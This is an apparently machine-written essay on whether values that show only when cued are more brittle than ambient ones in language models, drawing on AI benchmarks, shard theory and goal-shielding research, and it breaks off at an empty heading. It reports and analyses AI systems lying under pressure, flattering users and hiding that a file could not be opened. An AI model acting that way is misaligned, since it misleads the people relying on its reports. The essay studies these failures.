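# Context-activated and ambient values and the stability of AI character

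## Always-active values, cued values and what "brittle" could mean

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. The companies that release such models train them further to act as assistants with a particular character, or persona, which includes a set of values. A value here is a consideration, such as honesty or avoiding harm, that regularly influences what an agent says or does. Some values show in nearly everything a model writes, while others show only when something in the situation activates them. Whether the second kind is weaker depends on what activates it and on what "weaker" means, though it can look more likely to fail when circumstances change.

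Two models might differ only in their honesty. The first, without being asked to be frank, tells a programmer that her fix does not work, tells a novelist that the middle chapters drag, and mentions at the end of a summary that it could not open one of the files. The second does all of this when the prompt mentions honesty, but otherwise it praises the chapters and does not mention the file it could not open.

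In the first model, honesty is an ambient value, meaning that it influences behaviour wherever it is relevant, without a reminder or special setting. In the second, it is a context-activated value, which influences behaviour only when some cue in the situation is present. These labels are not established technical terms, but they mark a useful contrast, and real models can fall between the two. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, tested a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that took the model through four stages of reasoning and pushed it to acknowledge what it knew and where its instructions conflicted. With the prompt, the model's honesty score rose from 44.8% to 56.8%. Much of its honesty therefore did not depend on the prompt, and it was still often dishonest when the prompt was present.

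### Relevant and incidental cues

A relevant cue is a feature of the situation that makes a value matter to the decision, such as a threat of harm or a question whose true answer will disappoint. An incidental cue, such as the format of the text, changes whether the value shows in behavior but gives no reason for or against acting on it.

A value that shows only when a relevant cue appears may still be a constant disposition, just as glass is fragile before anything strikes it. A model that never mentions poison while sorting a spreadsheet may be just as averse to poisoning people as one that lectures about it, but the task gives no opportunity to find out. In personality psychology, *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) traces a version of this point to Gordon Allport, who argued in 1937 that different situations can activate the same tendency and produce quite different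 behaviour. For example, an agreeable person may express the same trait by reassuring a friend in one setting and accepting a compromise in another.

Dependence on an incidental cue is the worrying kind, because the cue can disappear while every reason for the value remains. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested for it directly by placing 60 short texts and pictures that convey a mood but no moral information (a picnic, a foul smell, a photograph of garbage) before moral questions. In clear-cut scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts cut the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would pick the moral action by about 30 percentage points on average. Compared with a neutral text, however, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model. Most of the 30-point drop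 therefore came from the presence of extra text, which is if anything a more incidental cue than the text's mood. Three of the four models in the text experiments had only three or four billion parameters, so these effect sizes may not carry over to the large models that most people use.

Making a model less sensitive to changes in context can go too far. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) warns of "contextual blindness", where a model is so robust to changes in a scenario that it also ignores the difference between a routine action and an urgent necessity. A good value should respond to relevant cues and ignore incidental ones, so a test that only counts how often a model's answer changes cannot distinguish a good value from a bad one.

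Sorting cues into the two groups takes moral judgement as well as data. When a user writes "be honest with me", the model has a fair reason to be blunter, but not to start reporting missing files, which the user needed to know about anyway. For the second model above, the mention of honesty is an incidental cue in nearly all the cases that matter.

### Four measures

People who call a value brittle may have any of four things in mind.

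Reach is the share of relevant situations in which a value influences behaviour. Strength when active is how far the value then changes behaviour, including against competing aims. A value can be low on one measure and high on the other. For example, a clerk might give no thought to privacy until a medical file lands on his desk, and then refuse to share it no matter who tries to persuade him. His concern for privacy has low reach and high strength.

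Failures of reach and failures of strength are hard to separate in practice, as an early honesty test shows. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first put models under pressure to state a falsehood, for example by having them draft a text whose author would gain from it. They then asked the same models about the same fact without pressure, to find out what the models took to be true, and counted a contradiction between the two answers as a lie. Across ten prominent models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Those models are long out of date, but the ambiguity in the design remains. A lie under pressure can mean that honesty never became active, which is a failure of reach, or that it was active but was outweighed by the competing aim, which is a failure of strength. Written reasoning sometimes helps to tell these apart. In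 the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the reasoning behind dishonest answers more often failed to recognise a conflict, which suggests a problem of reach. Yet in most cases overall the model did recognise that its instructions might lead to a dishonest claim, and where it went ahead anyway, the failure was one of strength.

Persistence is how long a value keeps influencing a conversation, or how long its influence lasts after its cue has gone. *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of conversations between language models, reports that the effects of steering a model's values often fade or revert during the conversation, although some methods kept their effect in the same direction under pressure from the other model.

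The last measure, resistance to training, is how well a value or behaviour survives further training of the model. Observing the finished model cannot reveal it, because a value could affect behaviour in every relevant case, take priority in every conflict and last through every conversation, and a modest amount of new training might still remove it. Resistance is desirable only in good values, since a bias that survives every attempt to train it away also scores highly.

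### Where a model's values come from

Values can enter a model's behaviour at four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text and picks up human patterns of valuing from it. Post-training then teaches it to act as an assistant with a particular character. Once the model is in use, a company that builds on it can add a system prompt, and the conversation supplies further instructions, examples and pressure. Only the first two stages change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who can edit the prompt can quickly remove what the last two contribute.

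Some sensitivity to context seems to arise very early in training. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a model without instruction training, already expressed different values from different perspectives and under pressure. Pretraining may therefore supply the capacity, which later training adjusts. The comparison uses only one pair of models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

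Prompts contribute values even when nobody means them to. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that every prompt carries commitments about what counts as a good answer and whom it serves. For example, asking for an objective analysis of why stricter migration controls improve social cohesion presupposes that they do. Values from a prompt and values from training may also depend partly on different neurons, as *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports.

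Some behaviours appear to depend more on training, and others more on the prompt. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, ran eleven models through behavioural tasks in separate sessions, with nothing from one session visible in the other. Implicit bias, meaning stereotyped associations, was almost perfectly stable across sessions. Honesty, which they measured as consistency in stated confidence, was partly stable, and sycophancy, the habit of going along with other people's opinions, was not stable at all. They conclude that training fixes implicit bias and that the immediate prompt drives sycophancy. The most stable of the three behaviours was a fault, which is a reason to treat whether a value is stable and whether it is good as separate questions.

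Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, define a model's values as a latent and stable structure of preferences that shows across diverse contexts. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and sort the influences on the answers into the model's weights, the prompt and the model's step-by-step reasoning. They report that models "swing" with small changes of wording but also show "rigidity", a tendency to return to the same positions when someone tries to correct them. If both descriptions are right, a model can express its values inconsistently across contexts and still strongly resist correction. Part of their evidence for rigidity is weak, though. They asked two models to predict the emoji in a tweet and found that the models repeated their answers more often than they got them right, but a model can repeat a wrong emoji for reasons unrelated to values.

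### What a missing cue costs

A worked example shows when dependence on a cue does damage. Model A acts on a value in 80% of the cases where the value is relevant, whatever the prompt contains. Model B acts on it in 95% of relevant cases when a certain cue is present, and in 35% when the cue is absent. If the cue is present in a share *q* of relevant cases, B's overall rate is

0.95*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*) = 0.35 + 0.60*q*

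which equals A's rate of 0.80 at *q* = 0.75.

| Share of relevant cases with the cue (*q*) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 65% |
| 0 (someone removes the cue) | 80% | 35% |

So B is the better model wherever the cue is common, and a tester whose questions all contain the cue would measure 95% and prefer it. This becomes a problem when *q* in use differs from *q* in the test, or when someone with an interest in the outcome controls *q*. For example, an operator can lower B from 95% to its worst score by deleting the one line of the system prompt that contains the cue.

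How often B acts on the value depends on whether the cue is relevant or incidental. If the cue is fully relevant, meaning that the value has no bearing without it, then every relevant case contains the cue, so *q* is 1 by definition and B acts on the value 95% of the time. The model may still miss the cue, for example when a harmful request is worded innocently. If the cue is incidental, *q* can take any value.

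The break-even point also falls as B's rate without the cue rises. If training raised that rate from 35% to 65% and changed nothing else, B would match A at *q* = 0.5, and in the worst case B's rate would be 15 points below A's instead of 45. For a cued value, the rate without the cue is therefore the first number to ask for, and a single overall score hides it.

The arithmetic assumes that cases with the cue are no easier than cases without it. This may not hold for real prompts, because people who mention honesty may ask different questions from people who don't. Measuring B's two rates properly requires an experiment that changes only the cue.

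### If-then profiles in people

Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago. For most of the twentieth century, they looked for traits such as conscientiousness by checking whether people who showed more of a trait in one situation also showed more of it in others. The correlations were low but above zero. The usual remedy was to average each person's behaviour over many situations and treat the variation as error. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, thought this discarded the most informative part. They compared researchers who did this to a meteorologist who knows that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles on average but takes no interest in what makes the weather change.

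Their main evidence came from a six-week residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. The children had emotional disturbances, according to Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a textbook figure from the same research. Before the main observations, researchers asked children and staff to describe individual campers and noted the conditions they added unprompted, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The features that stood out were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. The researchers used these features to choose five situations: a peer teasing or threatening the child, an adult warning the child, an adult imposing a time-out, a peer making a friendly approach, and an adult giving praise. Observers then followed each child for an average of 167 hours.

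The researchers scored each child against the camp average for each situation, which removed the situation's general effect and left the child's own pattern of departures from the norm. They calculated this profile twice, from two separate sets of encounters, and correlated the two versions. If traits were only overall levels with random noise around them, the average correlation should have been zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk, all statistically significant. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult issued a warning, and less aggressive than average when a peer approached kindly (stability 0.89). Child 28 showed nearly the reverse, with most aggression after a friendly approach (0.49). The pair in the Macmillan figure had similar overall levels of verbal aggression but very different triggers,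 which averaging across situations would have hidden.

A second set of data came from 63 college students whose conscientiousness Mischel and a colleague had observed in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who thought of themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the rest. But their if-then profiles had a stability of close to 0.5, while the other students' profiles had almost none.

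Mischel and Shoda explain such profiles with a fixed network inside the person. Its parts are ways of interpreting events, expectations, feelings, goals and values, and plans for action. Features of a situation activate some of these parts, which activate or inhibit others, and behaviour comes out at the end. The network stays the same from Monday to Tuesday, and the behaviour differs because the input differs. (The if-then plans that people form on purpose are another matter: no child at the camp chose a profile.)

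For context-activated values, this supports the limited claim that behaviour that varies with the situation can come from something stable, so variation alone is not evidence of brittleness. The correlations are moderate at best, each child's figure rests on only five situations, and the least stable of the four behaviours was prosocial talk, the one closest to a good value. A stable profile also doesn't show that a value applies across many situations. Child 9 very consistently responded to adult warnings with aggression, and a model that lies whenever a deadline comes up would have an equally stable profile.

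### Shard theory and its critics

Shard theory goes further and makes context part of what a value is. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, proposed it in 2022 as an account of how people acquire values, in the hope of learning how AI systems might. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. In its example, a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward centre responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke, creating an influence that favours friendship in similar contexts.

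Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard, and they illustrate its growth with a baby learning to get juice. When she happens to sip some, the reward from the taste of sugar strengthens a reflex to reach for a pouch she can see. Once she has a rough model of the room, she learns to turn around when the juice is behind her. Later she can plan, and the juice shard "bids", in their metaphor, for plans that lead to juice. Several shards may be active at once and bid against each other. A shard is most active in contexts like those that formed it.

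The shard account offers an explanation for a well-known puzzle in ethics. Most people would ruin good shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the price of those shoes to save a distant one. On this account, people learned to care about children mostly face to face, so a visible child activates that care more strongly. Many moral philosophers would consider distance an incidental cue. If they are right, ordinary human kindness depends considerably on incidental cues. If the account also holds for language models, a value that post-training reinforced only in friendly chat would have less influence during a long programming task.

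Part of the theory's claim about context is true by definition, because Pope and Turner use "value" for any contextual influence on decisions. They accept that this includes a liking for doughnuts. Under this definition, ambient values are values activated in a very wide range of contexts. The practical question about any value is how wide its range is and which cues mark its limits.

Critics complained early on that the theory neither defined a shard precisely nor gave a procedure for finding one in a neural network. Others said that it only renamed the familiar idea that networks are bundles of rules of thumb. Turner replied to the second criticism that the theory adds an account of how small influences interlock and build up into intelligent behaviour. He turned to experiments to address the first. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues,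 2023, with Turner as senior author) studied a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner.

The team tried to predict the network's choice in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They used three distances: corner to cheese, decision point to cheese in steps, and decision point to cheese in a straight line. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance improved the predictions even after they controlled for the number of steps. This is a small, clear case of an incidental cue, because a straight line through walls doesn't measure how far the network must travel.

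The team also found eleven channels inside the network that track where the cheese is. When they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. So at least one trained network has more than one goal and selects between them partly by context. This doesn't show that honesty in a language model works the same way, and the gain of 11 points over a constant guess leaves many of the network's choices unexplained.

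The mazes also suggest how such dependence arises. Throughout training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned the same reward, so training could not distinguish them. One critic of shard theory has argued that training on more varied tasks reduces the problem, because fewer incidental features then correlate perfectly with reward, which leaves less room for goals that depend on them.

Pope and Turner assume that the human brain learns most of its circuits from a roughly random start, and that the genome supplies little more than simple reward circuitry. One objection is that twin studies find genetic influence on moral, political and religious values. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, put average heritability at 0.49, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about half of the differences between people. Turner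 replied that genes can influence a value without encoding it directly. He noted that mathematical ability is heritable too, though evolution is unlikely to have encoded mathematics in the genome. Genes might set how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how their first connections form. This reply makes the theory compatible with the twin data but adds no evidence for it. The dispute has little bearing on the question of cues, since an inherited value can depend on context as much as a learned one.

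The objection most relevant to AI is that shards may be a passing stage. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion, one contributor grants that the theory describes current language models fairly well but expects it to fail as systems become more intelligent and reflective. Such a system might become more coherent until, in every context, it pursues whichever of its competing goals won out. Defenders can answer that the theory already allows for this. LawrenceC's list of nine theses, the discussion's starting point, includes the claim that "agentic shards will seize power". He describes how a shard that can plan may steer away from contexts that activate its rivals, as a dieter avoids the sweets aisle. The rivals then go without reinforcement and fade, so a context-activated value could disappear without ever losing a direct conflict.

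It is also unclear how reflection would change an agent's values. Suppose someone cares about the people in front of him and notices that he cares less about those out of sight. He can resolve the inconsistency by extending his concern to everyone, or by deciding that the people in front of him never had a special claim to it. Critics argue that shard theory gives no basis for predicting which of the two an AI system would choose.

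## Laboratory studies of how active goals suppress others

In shard theory, values compete for influence over each decision. Psychologists have tested a more specific idea, that an active goal makes it harder for people to think of competing goals. If that is true, a value that depends on a cue could be strong once the cue appears, because it would meet little competition. But a person concentrating on a task could also fail to think of a value that normally needs no cue.

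### Measuring what comes to mind

Accessibility is how readily an idea or goal comes to mind. Asking people about a goal makes them think of it, so researchers usually infer accessibility from how quickly people respond to related words. In a lexical decision task, participants see a string of letters and press one key if it forms a word and another if it doesn't. Researchers take faster recognition of "exam" as a sign that the idea of exams is more accessible.

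What people have just seen affects this speed. *On the psychology of environmental preferences* describes a classic experiment in which people recognised "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "airplane". The standard explanation treats memory as a network in which activity in one idea spreads to linked ideas. Psychologists call the first word a prime. If a prime suppresses the idea behind a word, people should recognise that word more slowly than they would after a neutral prime.

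Accessibility mainly affects a value's reach. A value is unlikely to influence a decision if it doesn't come to mind, but even when it comes to mind immediately, other considerations may still outweigh it. Whether primes also change behavior is a separate and more disputed question.

### Constant ideas against recent ones

Psychologists call an idea chronically accessible if it comes to a person's mind easily nearly all the time. For example, one person notices straight away whether a new acquaintance is kind, and another notices whether he is clever. Chronically accessible ideas are the nearest thing in this research to ambient values. An idea that a prime has just activated is temporarily accessible, which is closer to a context-activated value.

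Chronic and temporary accessibility can have additive effects, as Bargh, Bond and colleagues (1986) found in *The Additive Nature of Chronic and Temporary Sources of Construct Accessibility*. They compared people who did or did not have a chronically accessible idea of kindness or shyness. They flashed related words at some participants too quickly for conscious reading, then had everyone form an impression of a person from an ambiguous description. The chronic idea and the flashed words each influenced the impression independently. Something similar may have happened in the coding model that was partly honest without a special system prompt and more honest with one.

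Two years later, Bargh, Lombardi and Higgins (1988) compared the effects of chronic accessibility and recent priming in *Automaticity of Chronically Accessible Constructs in Person × Situation Effects on Person Perception*. Participants read about behaviour that fits two different traits, such as never changing one's mind, which could be persistent or stubborn. One trait was chronically accessible to the participant, and the researchers had just primed the other. The primed trait dominated judgements made within seconds of the prime, but the chronic trait dominated after about two minutes.

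The researchers' explanation compares an idea to a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Each use charges the idea up, and the charge then drains away, more slowly for ideas that a person uses often. Some invented numbers show how this produces a crossover. Suppose a prime raises an idea to 100 and the charge halves every 30 seconds, while the chronic idea stays at 25. After *t* seconds the primed idea stands at

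100 × (1/2)^(*t*/30)

which falls to 25 at *t* = 60. Doubling the initial charge to 200 delays the crossover by only 30 seconds. Doubling the time the charge takes to halve delays it by 60. Repeating the prime once a minute would keep the primed idea ahead indefinitely, even at its original strength.

This is the closest human test of how constantly active ideas compare with cued ones. The cued idea had more influence at first, but the constantly active idea had more after a two-minute delay. The result applies only loosely to values, because participants were interpreting a stranger's behaviour and had nothing at stake. A language model also has no obvious equivalent of the delay. A system prompt stays word for word in the text the model reads, so if its influence fades, the cause must be something other than activation decaying with time.

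Weak evidence suggests that a cue can have a lasting effect. In *Rapid recovery of accessibility*, DeCoster tested whether priming an idea makes it easier to prime again once the first effect has worn off. An experiment on attitudes found no such benefit after one week or after six. A second experiment found that primes for a trait worked better if participants had also received primes for it six weeks earlier. If the second result is right, people who are often reminded of a value might come to need less of a reminder.

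### Six studies of goal shielding

The trait experiments did not test commitment, because participants had no goal to achieve by calling a man stubborn. *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002) reports six studies of "goal shielding", in which activating a goal that a person is committed to makes alternative goals less accessible. In the basic method, students named goals of their own and then had to recognise a word for one of them. They were slower when a word for another of their goals had briefly flashed beforehand than when a neutral word had. A simple network of linked ideas would predict the reverse, because a person's goals are presumably linked and one should bring the next to mind.

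People suppressed competing goals more when they were more committed to the active goal. In *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit*, a dissertation from Kruglanski's group, Köpetz (2007) likewise found that high commitment reduced an alternative goal's influence. Suppression also varied with tenacity (how doggedly a person sticks to goals) and the need for cognitive closure (the wish for a definite answer). Both traits plausibly favour suppression, because a competing goal reopens a question that such a person would rather leave settled.

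Anxiety and depression also affected shielding, but later accounts differ on how. In the handbook chapter *Motivation*, Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen write that anxiety and sadness hinder it. *Suicide Prevention Measures at High-Risk Locations*, a review, cites research in which more anxious people suppressed alternatives more. The original abstract lists both moods as moderators without giving a direction. Any argument that assumes a particular effect of anxiety is therefore poorly supported.

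Suppression was also stronger when the alternative served the same overall purpose as the active goal, and weaker when the alternative helped to achieve it. For example, suppose a student who wants to get fit has decided to go running. Swimming would serve the same purpose, so thinking about the pool gives her a reason to skip the run. Learning Spanish competes for her time but cannot replace the exercise. Buying running shoes makes the run more likely, so suppressing that goal would be counterproductive.

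In the broader theory of goal systems developed by Kruglanski and others, goals compete for limited attention and effort, so whatever one gains another loses. Scarcity alone doesn't explain the same-purpose result. If swimming and Spanish would each take an hour, they compete equally for the student's time, yet swimming should be more strongly suppressed. Shielding seems to depend on whether an alternative could replace the active goal, as well as on how much time, attention or effort it would take.

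In the six studies, shielding also helped people pursue and attain their goals. But shielding protects whichever goal is active, so it isn't always good. *Internal security vs. external options* uses the theory to explain unethical acts on an employer's behalf. Drawing on earlier work, it adds that people are less likely to suppress goals they see as necessities than goals they see as aspirations, a qualification that may matter for values.

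Shielding also changes as a person works. According to Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, people who think about the progress they have made shield the goal less and become more open to other goals. Merely intending to make progress can have the same effect. If they interpret the same actions as a sign of commitment, they shield the goal more. So finishing half a report could either free a person to think about something else or make her more single-minded, depending on whether she sees it as progress or as a sign of commitment.

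But a person who blocks out distractions may also miss something that should interrupt her. The same chapter describes an experiment on prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when a later cue appears. People shielded the main task more, and watched less for other important information, when the task was most at risk of being disrupted, and they went back to watching when it ran smoothly. This may be the most relevant human result for ambient values, which depend on noticing relevant cues while attention is on something else.

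### Size and replication

No direct replication of the six studies appears to exist. The nearest test from another laboratory is Veling and van Knippenberg (2006), *Shielding Intentions from Distraction*. In it, 71 students memorised six fruits and six animals, then did a lexical decision task in which they also had to press the space bar after three of the words (for example, peach, melon and mango). Students took an average of 698 milliseconds to recognise the other words in the same category, such as grape, and 668 milliseconds to recognise words in the other category. This 30-millisecond difference is small (*d* = 0.20). Students who slowed down more on the distracting words also tended to press the space bar faster (partial correlation −0.28), which fits the idea that suppression protects the intention.

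A second experiment, with 55 students, made the intention harder to keep in mind by showing each of five target words only once in 92 trials. Veling and van Knippenberg again report slower recognition of distracting words.

A simpler explanation for the slowing is that students may have had to check whether "grape" was on the list, but not "lion", and this check could account for the extra 30 milliseconds. Students recognised the listed fruits, which would need the same check, in 672 milliseconds, almost as fast as the animals. This counts against the explanation, but a match may be quicker to confirm than a mismatch. The first experiment was also small for an effect of this size. If the true effect were as large as the observed one, an identical experiment would reach statistical significance only about six times in ten.

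Other findings suggest limits to shielding. In *Consider it done!* (2011), Masicampo and Baumeister gave participants unfulfilled goals and then unrelated tasks. The goals stayed highly accessible, caused intrusive thoughts during reading and worsened performance on anagrams, though making a specific plan removed these effects. Working on a task therefore doesn't reliably push other goals out of mind. Participants may have cared more about the unfulfilled goals than about a laboratory anagram, and the theory can explain the result if those were the goals they were committed to. But the theory predicts rather little if researchers can decide which goal was dominant after seeing the results.

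Findings on behaviour under goal conflict are also mixed. Freund and Tomasik (2021), in *Managing conflicting goals through prioritization?*, gave 185 adults two puzzles at once, with four minutes per round and instructions to try to solve both. People who did much better on one puzzle than on the other reported a worse mood and more conflict between the tasks, which would be odd if favouring one goal made people forget the other. In a second study of 117 people, with more lenient instructions, the link with felt conflict disappeared. The studies show that a person can put one goal first while remaining uncomfortably aware of another, but they don't refute shielding, because neither measured accessibility.

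### Shielding or retrieval-induced forgetting

McCulloch, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Inhibition in goal systems*, proposed a different cause. On their account, recalling one goal, or one means of reaching it, suppresses its competitors. This applies to goals the idea of retrieval-induced forgetting, which memory researchers usually study with lists of words. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* describes a typical experiment, in which people study pairs such as FOOD–BREAD, FOOD–CHERRY and DRINKS–SCOTCH, then practise recalling some of them by completing FOOD–B__. Later they remember BREAD best, but they remember CHERRY less well than SCOTCH, although they practised neither.

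In two experiments, McCulloch and colleagues found that repeatedly recalling one means to a goal suppressed other means to the same goal. For example, a woman who keeps recalling that she can get fit by running would find it harder to think of swimming. The experiments show that recall can produce something very like shielding, but not that it produced the 2002 results of Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, who studied goals rather than means.

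Both accounts can explain the same-purpose result, so it doesn't help to choose between them. Shielding would suppress swimming because it is a substitute for running, but swimming is also a competitor in memory because it is linked to the same thought of getting fit. Memory experiments also show more forgetting of stronger competitors. *Tracking induced forgetting across both strong and weak memory representations* found more forgetting for related items that people had remembered strongly than for those they had remembered moderately well.

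Commitment is better evidence for shielding, because people aren't committed to words like BREAD. But people presumably think more often about the goals they are committed to, so they have had more practice recalling them. Separating the effects of commitment and practice would require an experiment that varies commitment while keeping the amount of recall the same.

Retrieval-induced forgetting may not involve suppression either. Practice might make BREAD so strong that it gets in the way whenever people search their memory for foods, while the memory of CHERRY is unchanged. Researchers can test this with a new cue unrelated to BREAD, such as RED–C__. If people also struggle to recall CHERRY from that cue, the memory of CHERRY itself has weakened. *A comment on the Revised Diffusion Model for Conflict tasks (RDMC)* describes this cue-independent forgetting as one of the main arguments for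 suppression, and says suppression is still the dominant explanation.

Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022), in *Whither Inhibition?*, disagree. They think ordinary memory retrieval explains the forgetting better. They would treat inhibition as a result that people reach in other ways, such as by looking away from the cupcake, rather than as a mental process. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, a review, describes the mechanism as still under debate. Many studies have found the forgetting, but some prominent results have not replicated. FORRT's replication atlas entry *Retrieval induces adaptive forgetting of competing memories via cortical pattern suppression* records two attempts to reproduce the behavioural part of the original study, and neither found more forgetting for competitors than for targets.

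The dispute has practical consequences for reminders. A reminder that uses a different cue should bring a value back at full strength if a competing goal only blocks access to it, but should work less well if the goal suppresses the value itself.

### Consequences for cued and ambient values

If shielding occurs in people, a cued value would benefit from it when it becomes active. A clerk who thinks about privacy only when he receives a medical file might, for a while, find it harder to think about pleasing a colleague who asks to see it. Shielding would strengthen his concern for privacy in that situation without making him think about privacy in more situations.

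When someone focuses on a task, the task becomes the active goal, and an ambient value may compete with it. Honesty, for example, helps with writing an accurate report but gets in the way of writing a misleading advertisement. If the pattern that Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski found applies here, writing the advertisement would suppress honesty, and writing the report would suppress it less or not at all. The value would then be least accessible during the tasks that conflict with it most.

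The same-purpose result also leads to an odd prediction. When a model comments on a novelist's draft, tact and candour both serve the novelist, so active tact could suppress candour more than it suppresses a concern for privacy, which serves a different purpose. Nobody appears to have tested this in people or in models, but a test would be useful because the prediction isn't obvious.

A suppressed value looks like a weak one from the outside, and the honesty test by Ren and colleagues could not distinguish the two. In shielding, the competing aim would itself keep honesty from becoming active. More pressure would then produce more lies, just as it would if honesty were active but outweighed.

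It is uncertain how long such suppression would last. In the 1988 experiment, the chronic trait dominated after about two minutes, which suggests that a constant value may recover once some time has passed since its competitor was activated. But a long task keeps reactivating its own goal, so the suppression might not fade for an AI agent whose task competes with a standing instruction. If necessities do resist suppression better than aspirations, a firm rule against helping someone make poison would be less likely to be suppressed during such a task than a general hope of being candid.

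These experiments concern reach, strength and persistence, but not resistance to training, because none of them tried to change the participants' values. The participants mostly did quick tasks with words, and the evidence for shielding comes largely from one research group and has not been directly replicated. The results justify looking for suppression in language models, but they are only weak evidence that it occurs there.

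### What a model experiment would have to show

Lexical decision times don't transfer to language models, which in the standard design do the same amount of computation for each piece of text whatever it means. The obvious substitute is the probability that a model gives to words connected with a value. On its own this is misleading. A model gives every possible next word a score *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

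*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers all the others. For example, if the choice is among four words that all have a score of 0, each has a probability of 25%. One word belongs to the task goal, one to a competing value, and two are neutral. If a prompt raises the goal word's score to 2, its probability rises to 71% and the other three fall to 9.6% each. The value word has lost more than half its probability without being suppressed, since its score is still 0.

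Comparing the value word with a neutral word removes this effect, because

*p*(value) / *p*(neutral) = exp(*z*(value) − *z*(neutral))

and the goal word's score no longer appears. In the example the ratio stays at 1. If the prompt had also lowered the value word's score to −1, the ratio would have fallen to 0.37. A fall of this kind is the least that shielding requires, and it corresponds to the comparison that Veling and van Knippenberg made between fruits and animals.

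A word is a poor stand-in for a value, so the experiment should also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer while it reads or writes text. If researchers can find a pattern there that tracks honesty, they can check whether it weakens when the model takes on a competing task. They should compare this with a neutral task of the same length, because Shaw and colleagues found that extra text alone could change a small model's moral choices, and an experimenter could easily mistake that effect for suppression.

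If a task weakened every value equally, distraction would describe the effect better than shielding. Shielding predicts that a task suppresses competing values most, unrelated values less, and helpful values least. The effect should also grow with the model's commitment to the task, which experimenters could vary by changing the priority that the instructions give it. Limited attention by itself predicts neither the same-purpose effect nor any protection for helpful values.

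To address the account by McCulloch and colleagues, some trials should activate the task goal without making the model repeatedly state it or give examples of it. Researchers could then cue the competing value with something unrelated to the task. If the value returned at full strength, that would suggest the task had been blocking access to it, as BREAD may block CHERRY.

Finally, researchers would need to link the weakened pattern to behaviour. They would restore it to its usual level, leave the task unchanged, and see whether the model became honest again. If it did, suppression of the value had caused the lapse. If it still lied, the competing aim was probably outweighing honesty, and shielding would be the wrong explanation.

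## Trials of if-then plans

The shielding studies tested what happens to other goals when one goal becomes active. Trials of if-then plans test whether people act on a goal more often if they tie it to a cue in advance. There are hundreds of these trials, and they are the largest body of human evidence on whether a cue strengthens or weakens a commitment.

A goal intention specifies a result, as in "I want to eat healthily", while an implementation intention specifies a situation and a response, as in "if I crave a snack, then I will eat an apple". The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer drew this distinction in 1993, partly in response to an old dispute. *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021), a review of the field, traces the dispute to the psychologists Narziss Ach and Kurt Lewin. Ach thought an intention was only a link in memory between a situation and a response, whereas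 Lewin thought it worked more like a need. Gollwitzer proposed that people have both kinds of intention. If a plan is only a link, as Ach's view implies, the situation should produce the response even in someone who no longer cares about the result.

### How a plan is supposed to work

Forming a plan is thought to have two effects. It makes the situation in the "if" part more accessible, so the person notices and remembers it more easily. People pay attention to a planned cue even when doing so harms their performance on another task. The plan also links the situation to the response, so that someone who has planned to answer cravings with an apple, for example, reaches for one with little deliberation when a craving comes.

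If the response needs little thought, distraction shouldn't weaken it much. *The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions* (Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer, 2005) cites experiments in which plans worked as well under mental load as without it, including among people withdrawing from heroin. Bieleke and colleagues describe a brain-scanning study of 16 students who had to press a special button on rare trials. They pressed it on 76% of those trials with an if-then plan and on 65% with a goal alone. Their responses were linked to a brain area associated with reacting to stimuli when they had a plan, and to one associated with deliberate control when they had only a goal. The sample was very small, but Bieleke and colleagues report similar findings from later studies.

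### The size of the effect

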